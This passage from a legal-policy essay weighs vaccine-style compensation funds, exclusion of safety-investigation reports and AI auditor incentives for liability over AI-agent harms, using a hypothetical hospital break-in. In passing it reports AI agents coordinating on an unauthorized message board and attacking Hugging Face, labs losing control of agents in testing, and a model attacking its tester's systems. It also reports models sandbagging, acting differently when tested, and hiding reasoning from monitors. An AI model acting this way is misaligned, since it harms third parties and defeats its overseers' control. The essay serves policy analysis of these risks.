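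Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after it was linked to heart attacks and strokes, and Michigan's attorney general sued to recover public money spent on the drug. In 2011 a state appeals court ruled that the immunity law barred even the state's suit. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the law's repeal in December 2023, after 28 years in which Michigan patients could rarely bring claims that patients elsewhere could.

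### Vaccine injuries and the compensation fund

Michigan took away the claim without giving patients anything in return. When Congress limited claims over childhood vaccines in 1986, after manufacturers began leaving the market, it created a federal program that compensates injured people from a fund. They must apply to the program before they can sue the manufacturer, and most never sue. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, finances the fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

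The claimant files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the secretary of health and human services. A special master, a judicial officer who specializes in these cases, decides it without a jury. The claimant does not have to prove fault or a defect.

Causation depends largely on the vaccine injury table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptoms must appear. For example, it lists anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, if it begins within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If a claimant's injury matches an entry, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove another cause to avoid paying. If the injury isn't on the table, the claimant must prove causation with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

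A judge of the same court can overturn the special master's findings of fact only if they are arbitrary or capricious, and the case can then go to a federal appeals court. A claimant can also reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the suit cannot challenge the vaccine's design. The claimant can still sue over manufacturing errors and bring some claims over warnings.

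The program has drawbacks for claimants. Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has never raised the cap for inflation. Contested cases can take years. But the fund pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for many claimants who lose, so people with modest injuries can find a lawyer more easily than in an ordinary lawsuit.

The special masters have also handled a scientific dispute in which more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. After hearing extensive expert evidence in test cases, the special masters rejected the theory in 2009 and 2010, and the appeals failed.

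The table is more exposed to politics than those decisions are, because the health secretary can change it by regulation. The secretary must consult an advisory commission and allow at least 180 days for public comment, but need not follow the commission's advice. In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, the health department issued a rule that would have removed shoulder injuries from the table, although these had become the most common type of claim. The Biden administration rescinded the rule in April, before it took effect. The dispute was mainly about whether the program should pay for injuries caused by poor injection technique, which is a question of policy as much as medicine.

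Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025, had long promoted the autism theory that the special masters rejected. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on which vaccines to recommend. Its recommendations help determine which new vaccines the program covers. In July he called the compensation program broken and promised to fix it. Adding a condition as common as autism to the table could exhaust the fund. If a well-supported injury were removed, claimants would have to prove causation in each case.

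A new administration could similarly replace the experts who approve AI models, or change the criteria they use. An injured person can tell the jury about such changes if the approval counts only as evidence, but not if it ends the claim, because the case then never reaches a jury.

### The hospital case under each version

SB 3444 would not affect the single patient with kidney damage, whose injury is far below the threshold for critical harm. If the agent broke into many hospitals at once and seriously injured 99 patients, with $1 million in damages each, all of them could sue for negligence, and the developer could owe $99 million. If one more patient were seriously injured in the same incident, the harm would become critical under the bill, and none of the 100 could recover from the developer unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. They could still sue the hospitals or the company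 that rented the agent.

The May update would change little under the bill. A developer can rely on its evaluation of an earlier model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in the new model's capabilities or risk of critical harm. The developer makes that judgment first, and a court would examine it only after a disaster.

Approval on the model of *Riegel* would change the result. Suppose a federal agency studied how the agent behaved on hospital networks with those permissions, then approved it in March under a statute with the same preemption clause as the medical device statute. The patient could no longer argue that the permissions were too broad, even with proof that the yearly risk was 2% and that the $400,000 limit was worth buying.

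The update could revive the patient's claim. Device manufacturers generally need new approval for changes that affect safety, although the FDA lets them make some safety improvements while they wait for approval. If the developer released a riskier version in May without approval, the patient could sue over that violation but would have to prove that it led to the injury.

This version of the view is hard to apply to AI because developers update their systems often. If the agency spent 1,200 hours reviewing every update, developers would wait a long time for permission to fix known problems. If it spent 20 hours checking that each update resembled the previous system, the approval would be like the one in *Lohr*, which did not justify ending the claim.

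A compensation fund would avoid much of this difficulty. As long as the fund covered the updated agent, the patient would be paid whether or not the permissions were reasonable or anyone had approved the update. The disputed probability would affect the developer's fee, not the patient's payment. With the earlier figures of a million tasks a year and a $40 million loss, the fee would have to be 40 cents a task at a yearly risk of 1%, and 80 cents at 2%. If the fund misjudged the risk, it could correct the fee the next year.

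Writing the table would be harder. Anaphylaxis soon after an injection points strongly to the vaccine, but hospitals gave patients the wrong drugs long before AI agents existed. If the table covered every medication error at a hospital that used an agent, the fund would pay for many mistakes that no agent caused. A narrower entry could require logs showing that an agent had altered the patient's record before a doctor prescribed the drug. The patient in this case would qualify if those logs survived, so the fund would have to require developers and hospitals to keep them.

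## The view that safety investigations should stay out of court

A compensation fund could pay the patient without anyone learning why the agent broke in. Accident investigators try to find the cause, and they depend on what engineers and managers tell them. An engineer who had warned colleagues in May that the agent's permissions were too broad might say less if the patient's lawyer could use the investigators' conclusions to win damages. On this view, courts should exclude the conclusions of safety investigations, whichever side they favor. American law has excluded such conclusions in air crash cases since the 1930s.

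### How the aviation rule works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates American air crashes and reports their probable causes. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of such a report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over the accident. The statute overrides the ordinary rule that let jurors read the Navy investigator's opinion in *Beech Aircraft*.

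The board keeps its conclusions separate from its factual records. Its regulations let litigants use the factual reports of individual investigators, which cover matters such as wreckage, weather and maintenance. Investigators may also testify about facts they gathered, normally once and by deposition (sworn questioning outside the courtroom), but they may not give opinions. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation practice, notes that the wording of the statute, unlike that of the regulations, has no exception for facts.

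Lawyers therefore have to be careful about which document they cite. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* advises that courts admit at most the factual portions of an NTSB report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a Washington State case in which one side argued that it had used only factual findings, but the court still struck the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. An expert is safer relying on the investigators' own factual records than on the board's report.

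In *Berguido v. Eastern Air Lines* (1963), a federal appeals court described the rule as a compromise between complete secrecy, which would encourage frank disclosure, and giving litigants all the information. Another reason for the rule, the court thought, was that juries, not the agency, should decide what caused a crash.

The compromise mainly keeps the board's own opinion from the jury. It gives witnesses limited protection because the board usually publishes records of its interviews, so a victim's lawyer can read what an engineer said and then question the engineer under oath.

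Companies also have an advantage over victims in these investigations. Manufacturers get access to the investigation and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over, according to AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*. After a United jet crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the plaintiffs wanted to show the jury the NTSB's report, but United and the engine maker, General Electric, asked the court to exclude any reference to it (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, 1991).

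### English air crashes and American audit inspections

English courts, by contrast, can admit accident investigation reports as evidence. The Court of Appeal did so in *Rogers v Hoyle*, the biplane case, and was not persuaded that admitting the report would make witnesses less willing to help investigators. Under international rules, such investigations are not meant to assign blame, but the court held that a judge could still use the results.

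Separate rules restrict access to what witnesses told the investigators. A court can order disclosure only if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. An English judge can read the investigators' conclusions but may never see the interviews behind them. Protecting the interviews encourages candor more directly than excluding the report, although a witness may still fear what the investigators will conclude. British rules on shipping accidents, by contrast, exclude the report from liability cases unless a court decides otherwise.

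The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects inspections of the firms that audit listed companies. Congress passed the act after accounting scandals and created a board to carry out the inspections. Materials prepared by the board, or by a firm for the board's inspectors, are privileged, so investors cannot obtain them for a lawsuit. The board publishes part of each inspection report but withholds criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Investors can still ask the firm for its original audit files.

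*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. If lawmakers also copied the privilege, the patient could still use the auditor's report on the developer, but not the inspectors' criticism of the auditor. The paper also supports legal protection for good-faith auditors, provided it leaves no gap in liability.

### The Hugging Face investigation and California's lawsuit

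After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

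OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies and a later compromise of its systems. The report is therefore much more informative about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had been careless.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

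The complaint probably relies on METR's findings, at least indirectly. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint gives the same two figures, about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not name METR. The state could have taken the numbers from OpenAI's report, which drew on METR's work. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* attributes the 700 figure to METR and Redwood.

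Those numbers show how large the attack was, but the state's case for carelessness depends more on other sources. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta quotes OpenAI's own safety publications against it. Vinyas (2026) notes in *Vinyas's Shortform* that the suit also rests partly on the state's own investigation. The state says OpenAI admitted to it that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

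The aviation rule would not keep METR's report out of this case because the rule applies only to suits for damages, and California is seeking court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, is also seeking a court order. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for damages, but it indicated that it would not take legal action, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

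Even if courts excluded investigators' reports, developers would still have reasons to say less in public, because plaintiffs can quote their statements against them. Four nonprofits sued five developers in November, and their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

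### The terms on which evaluators work inside labs

Anthropic described METR's new access in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and OpenAI described its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. Mills (2026) writes in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that OpenAI announced its four assessors on the day California sued.

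| Arrangement | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, with unredacted transcripts from an agreed period | METR published the report, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each assessor | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

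In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also stated publicly that, except where noted, OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions. A similar statement would help a court, because jurors need to know whether the defendant removed anything important.

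These terms are fairly generous by recent standards. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can influence what assessors examine and publish. For an earlier METR report on risks at four companies, participants could approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. However, METR has published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, so access does not always prevent criticism.

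The access is still voluntary, and fear of losing it can affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The footnote does not mention lawsuits, but if plaintiffs started winning damages with such reports, a developer's lawyers would probably ask for a narrower scope and more redactions.

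So far there is no sign that lawsuits have had this effect. OpenAI announced its new assessors seven weeks after the first suit over Hugging Face, though it may have negotiated their terms earlier. It also uses outside scrutiny in its own defense, and its spokesperson told the Associated Press that its response to the incident included publishing independent reports. A rule that kept those reports from a jury would deprive OpenAI as well as the plaintiffs of them.

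Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. American courts protect examiners' opinions and recommendations, though not purely factual material, and a judge can override the protection for good cause. But a bank cannot refuse to admit its examiners, and an airline cannot stop the NTSB from investigating. In both industries, the public gets compulsory access in return for limits on what litigants can use. An AI developer that could still end its evaluators' access would receive the protection without providing compulsory access in return.

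An exclusion rule is therefore worth considering only if investigations of serious incidents are compulsory. METR already wants companies to log incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether legal protection makes people report more

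The evidence for this view is thin. The most striking example is Denmark, which in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. But the same reform made it an offense not to report, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the protection. Protecting individual controllers from punishment is also different from protecting their employer against damages.

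Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid penalties from the federal aviation regulator. The system has collected roughly two million reports since 1976, but nobody knows how many pilots would have reported without that promise. Congress made certain hospital safety reports privileged in 2005, and more than half of general hospitals later joined the program. That suggests hospitals value the privilege, but it isn't evidence that their staff report more errors because of it.

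A better test would compare similar investigations with and without an exclusion rule. British air accident investigators have worked under *Rogers v Hoyle* for more than a decade, while American investigators still have the statutory bar. But the two systems differ in so many other ways that a simple comparison would prove little. The candor argument is plausible, particularly for employees who fear for their jobs, but it doesn't justify depriving victims of important evidence unless they get something in return.

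### What victims would lose

A safety investigation may give a victim the only explanation of what an agent did. California can issue subpoenas, but its Attorney General says OpenAI answered them with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling the state. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account.

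Individual plaintiffs can also use discovery, but someone has to analyze what they receive. METR's researchers had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used $400,000 in computing credits, which is more than many injury claims are worth.

The usual compromise is to admit an investigation's factual records and exclude its conclusions. Records and conclusions are harder to separate for AI agents than for a damaged engine. A server log is plainly a factual record. METR's figure of 700 attackers is a finding of fact, but it depends on how the researchers reconstructed and classified the agents' activity. Their view that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers, is an inference about motive. A statute should list the records courts can use, such as logs, permissions,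 model versions and test results. It should also require developers to preserve these records and give victims access to them.

### The hospital case under the aviation rule

Suppose the state orders an investigation after the June break-in. The investigators recover the agent's logs and interview the engineer who had objected to its permissions. They conclude that narrower permissions would have stopped the break-in and that the developer should have known this.

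The patient's lawyer could show the jury the logs and permission settings and call the engineer as a witness, but could not use the investigators' conclusions, so the patient would have to pay an expert to work through the same records. If that cost $150,000 and the patient had a 40% chance of winning $300,000, the lawsuit would not be worth bringing, because the expected recovery would be $120,000. It would be worth bringing if the conclusions were admissible and an expert could explain them for $30,000.

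The rule would also leave the March audit in evidence, because an audit is not an accident investigation. Jurors might hear that the developer followed its own framework in March, but not that investigators later blamed its permissions for the break-in. Legislators could avoid this by letting the patient use the investigators' conclusions whenever the developer relies on an earlier audit.

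## Whether expert bodies judge more accurately than courts

Much of the disagreement over how much legal weight to give expert findings is about how often courts and expert bodies are wrong, which researchers can in principle measure. Keeping investigators' conclusions from a jury does little harm if jurors would reach the right answer anyway, and if an auditor is nearly always right, there is little harm in making its conclusions binding. Nobody has yet compared courts and expert bodies on the same AI cases. The best evidence about courts comes from medical malpractice claims, and the best evidence about auditors comes from factories in India.

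### How closely malpractice payments track medical error

For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers averaged 1.6 hours per file. On a scale of 1 to 6, they scored how strongly the evidence showed that a medical error had harmed the patient, with 4 or more counting as an error. The researchers then checked which patients had received money.

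The outcome matched the physicians' view in 73% of claims. In 16%, the patient got nothing despite an error, and in 10% the patient got money without one. The chance of payment rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, from 19% at a score of 1 to 84% at a score of 6.

Most of these claims never reached a verdict, so the 73% covers the whole liability system, including settlements. The paper reports that at trial, patients won 39 of the 91 claims in which the reviewers found an error and 11 of the 117 in which they found none. Verdicts therefore matched the reviewers in 145 of 208 cases, or 70%. Of the 63 mismatches, 52 favored the defendant, which does not fit the fear that jurors side with an injured patient regardless of the evidence. But insurers tend to settle the clearest claims, so the tried cases were probably harder than average.

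The physicians were not always right either. A second reviewer, unaware of the first review, examined about a tenth of the files. The two reviewers' agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since reviewers found errors in about 63% of claims, this implies that two physicians agreed roughly 83% of the time. The liability system agreed with a physician 73% of the time, so it did only somewhat worse than another physician would have. The kappa is uncertain enough that there may have been no difference.

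Agreement also varied by type of claim. It was high for surgery (0.80) and much lower for missed or delayed diagnoses (0.42). Judging whether an AI agent had adequate safeguards may be more like judging a diagnosis, since reviewers have to decide what someone should have noticed.

The study has two relevant weaknesses. The reviewers could see from the files who had received money, which may have biased their judgments toward the outcome and inflated the agreement. They also judged medical error, which is similar but not identical to negligence.

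However accurate the system was, it was slow and expensive. Claims closed an average of five years after the injury, and lawyers, experts and other overhead cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

### Judges, juries and hindsight

Another way to test juries is to ask the judges at jury trials how they would have decided the cases. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this for thousands of American trials in the 1950s and published the main results in *The American Jury* (1966). In civil cases, judge and jury agreed on liability 78% of the time, and when they disagreed, the jury favored the claimant about as often as the defendant. In criminal cases, they disagreed no more often when the judge thought the evidence was difficult.

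Agreement between judges and juries suggests that juries mostly understand what they hear, but not that their verdicts are correct, because a misleading expert can lead both to the same mistake.

Courts and expert bodies are both vulnerable to hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had happened, and 57% thought the city was negligent. An auditor who reports before an injury avoids this bias, but investigators who arrive afterward do not.

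These studies provide little evidence about AI cases. Malpractice reviewers had medical charts and shared training, and they could compare a doctor's conduct with established practice. There is no similar body of practice for AI agents, and if a patient can't afford an expert on them, the jury may hear only the developer's account. The malpractice figures also leave out everyone who never made a claim, and Studdert and colleagues note that most patients injured by negligence don't sue. An auditor can find a dangerous model before anyone is hurt, without waiting for someone to bring a dispute, as a court must.

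### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about auditors comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire a certified auditor every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

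Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of the 473 plants in their sample stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

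Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest auditors does not fully explain the improvement. Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

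The researchers made all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. California's SB 813 includes few of these changes, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company |
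| What is the fee? | Market price, about 24,000 rupees | An average of 45,000 rupees, set in advance | Reasonable market rates, whatever the result |
| Does anyone repeat the tests? | Rarely | Yes, for 20% of readings | The Act does not require it |
| Do accurate auditors earn more? | No | Yes, in the second year | The Act does not require it |

SB 813 stops a company from paying its independent verification organization (IVO) more for a favorable result, but the company can still hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the result. "Reasonable market rates" may not be much of a safeguard either. In Gujarat, a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but the market price was well below that, apparently because some auditors were skipping readings.

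California's Government Operations Agency could probably still require IVOs to accept random rechecks, since it writes the criteria for designating them. Rechecks would catch an evaluator who never ran the tests, but would be less useful against one who ran the wrong tests, because an AI agent's safety is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

Expert bodies can also protect their independence by refusing payment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its evaluations. METR does accept access to models and free computing credits, so it still depends on the companies for some of what it needs.

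### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Many contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. To sell them in the EU, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a certifier designated by a national government. It hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997.

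Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants inspected. The records could have revealed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. PIP's employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French regulators discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

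TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to assess the quality system, not to test implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records, although it had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. The German courts then rejected Schmitt's claim. But the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

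The case reflects poorly on courts as well as certifiers. Courts in the two countries gave patients different answers about the same certifier, though they were applying different national laws, and the French answer came 11 years after the fraud was exposed.

EU rules adopted in 2017 require notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. An AI auditor who reads only what the developer chooses to supply would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

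### What AI evaluators can establish today

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. The second requires more non-public information and a broader look at the organization. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so no AI auditor can currently rule out the kind of fraud that PIP committed.

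METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a conclusion can depend on access and reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

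The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm. They had less confidence in the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a statute made only the words "low risk" binding, it would leave out most of what a court would need to know.

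METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, on AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted many of the details, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A patient's expert would face the same difficulty at trial unless the judge ordered Anthropic to hand over the missing parts.

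A developer acting in good faith can also give auditors incomplete data. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced in July that its models had broken into outside systems three times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. The missed set contained evidence of a fourth break-in, and the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Staff found the mistake because they were preparing for outside scrutiny, but an auditor who relied on the first search would have repeated it.

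Test results also depend on the design of the test. Anthropic warned in November that seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, can change a safety score, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent.

Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Other models cheat on tests. In one cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some.

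The problem is getting worse. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews in May 2026 to examine how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might become less reliable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals.

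This weakens the case for binding audits, but it doesn't make juries more accurate. The patient's expert has to use the same kinds of tests and logs as the auditor. If the agent left no written reasoning before it broke into the hospital, neither of them can read its reasons. But the court knows that the break-in happened, which the March auditor could not, and it can look for the cause of that one event instead of anticipating every possible failure.

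### Why an update can make a finding expire

An audit covers a particular model with particular safeguards, permissions and uses. Once the developer changes one of these, the auditor's test results no longer describe the system in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

A quick retest does not solve this when the danger is rare. Even if the May update had doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, an auditor who reran a million tasks would almost certainly see no disaster and could easily conclude that the update changed nothing.

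The auditor could instead argue from what the update contained. A change to the agent's billing screen is unlikely to affect its behavior on a hospital network, while new training might affect it a lot. That argument may be sound, but it is a judgment about the update rather than a test result, and the other side should be able to contest it.

A finding can also become outdated when the reasons for it no longer hold. METR's October conclusion depended heavily on the limited abilities of the models Anthropic had by July 15, so it gives little reassurance about a stronger model, even one with identical safeguards. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it promised a further update if the published text changed in ways that affected its opinion.

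Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A legislature that gives audits a presumption could adopt the same rule. In the hospital case, the presumption would end with the May update unless the auditor had confirmed in writing that the conclusion still applied. The March report would remain useful as evidence of what the developer knew at the time.

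### Who pays for a wrong finding

If an auditor wrongly approves an agent and a court has to accept the approval, the patient may be able to sue only the auditor. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the lessons of financial law on claims against auditors. The traditional view is that auditors protect their reputations because they have many clients and would lose them all by covering up for one. This fails when a single client pays a large share of the fees, or when outsiders can't tell a bad audit from a good one. Both are likely for frontier AI, where there are few large developers and much of the evidence is secret.

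Some scholars would therefore make financial auditors and rating agencies strictly liable to outsiders. Opponents reply that auditors cannot see everything a client does and might face unlimited claims. In a 1931 case about an accountant's mistakes, Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who later wrote *Pokora*, worried about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Neither the US nor Germany holds auditors strictly liable to investors. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal, Germany increased auditors' liability to their own clients but gave investors no new right to sue.

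Langenbucher also rejects strict liability for AI auditors. One possible reason is the expense. Using the hospital figures, an auditor that had to cover a $40 million loss with a yearly probability of 2% would expect to pay $800,000 a year, so a firm charging $500,000 for an audit would refuse the work or raise its price. Liability for careless audits alone would cost much less and still give the auditor a reason to run the tests, though courts would have to decide what a careful AI audit involves.

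Langenbucher prefers public disclosure of auditors' methods, a short certificate or score for each client, and accreditation rules modeled on those for notified bodies. TÜV Rheinland was itself a notified body, so accreditation would need to come with surprise inspections and access to original records.

American courts are more willing to allow claims against certifiers for physical injuries than for investors' losses. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. The court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The hospital patient would have a harder case, having never seen the audit or chosen the agent.

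The draft Great American AI Act would shield IVOs from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. A shield may persuade cautious firms to enter a new market, and it does limited harm if an injured patient can still sue the developer and challenge the audit. It would be much harder to justify alongside a rule like Ohio's, because a patient injured after a careless verification might then be unable to recover damages from either the developer or the IVO.

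### How to measure who is more accurate

The most direct test of auditors' accuracy would be to give them systems with faults that the testers already know about. AISI ran a version of this test in December 2025 with ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained several models, some of them to sandbag, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Researchers could similarly give some agents excessive permissions or remove safeguards from them, without telling auditors which agents they had changed, and then count the faults that auditors miss and the sound agents they reject.

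Researchers could then give the same cases to mock juries, with an expert witness for each side. To measure the effect of hindsight, they would tell only half the jurors that the agent had injured someone. The study would need about 270 cases for each group to distinguish 73% accuracy from 83% with reasonable confidence. Real AI lawsuits will not produce that many judgments for years, so researchers would have to invent most of the cases.

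California and Connecticut could also test the effect of incentives by assigning some IVOs to developers at random, paying them from a common fund, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Connecticut's pilot will have at most five IVOs, so the states would probably need to combine their results. They could also repeat each audit after every major update and record how often the conclusion changes. A presumption might reasonably last until the next annual audit if the conclusion changed after one update in 50, but it should end with each update if the conclusion changed after one in three.

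In these experiments, researchers could score answers about permissions, failure rates and causes, because they would know the truth or could measure it. If the question is whether a reasonable developer would have spent $400,000 a year to limit the agent's permissions, they could only measure how often different juries, or different auditors, reach the same answer on the same facts.

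## How each rule changes what developers spend on safety

Developers decide how much to spend on safety before anyone is hurt, and the decision depends partly on how a court will later treat an expert body's certificate. If a certificate ends every claim, a developer gains nothing in court by doing more than the certificate requires. If the certificate counts for little and courts often make mistakes, even a careful developer may waste money on looking careful. Which problem is worse depends on how good the certificate is and how often courts make mistakes.

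### A certificate that falls short

Suppose a certified developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, an expected harm of $2 million. Better monitoring would cost $800,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. It would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so a careful developer would buy it, but the certificate doesn't require it.

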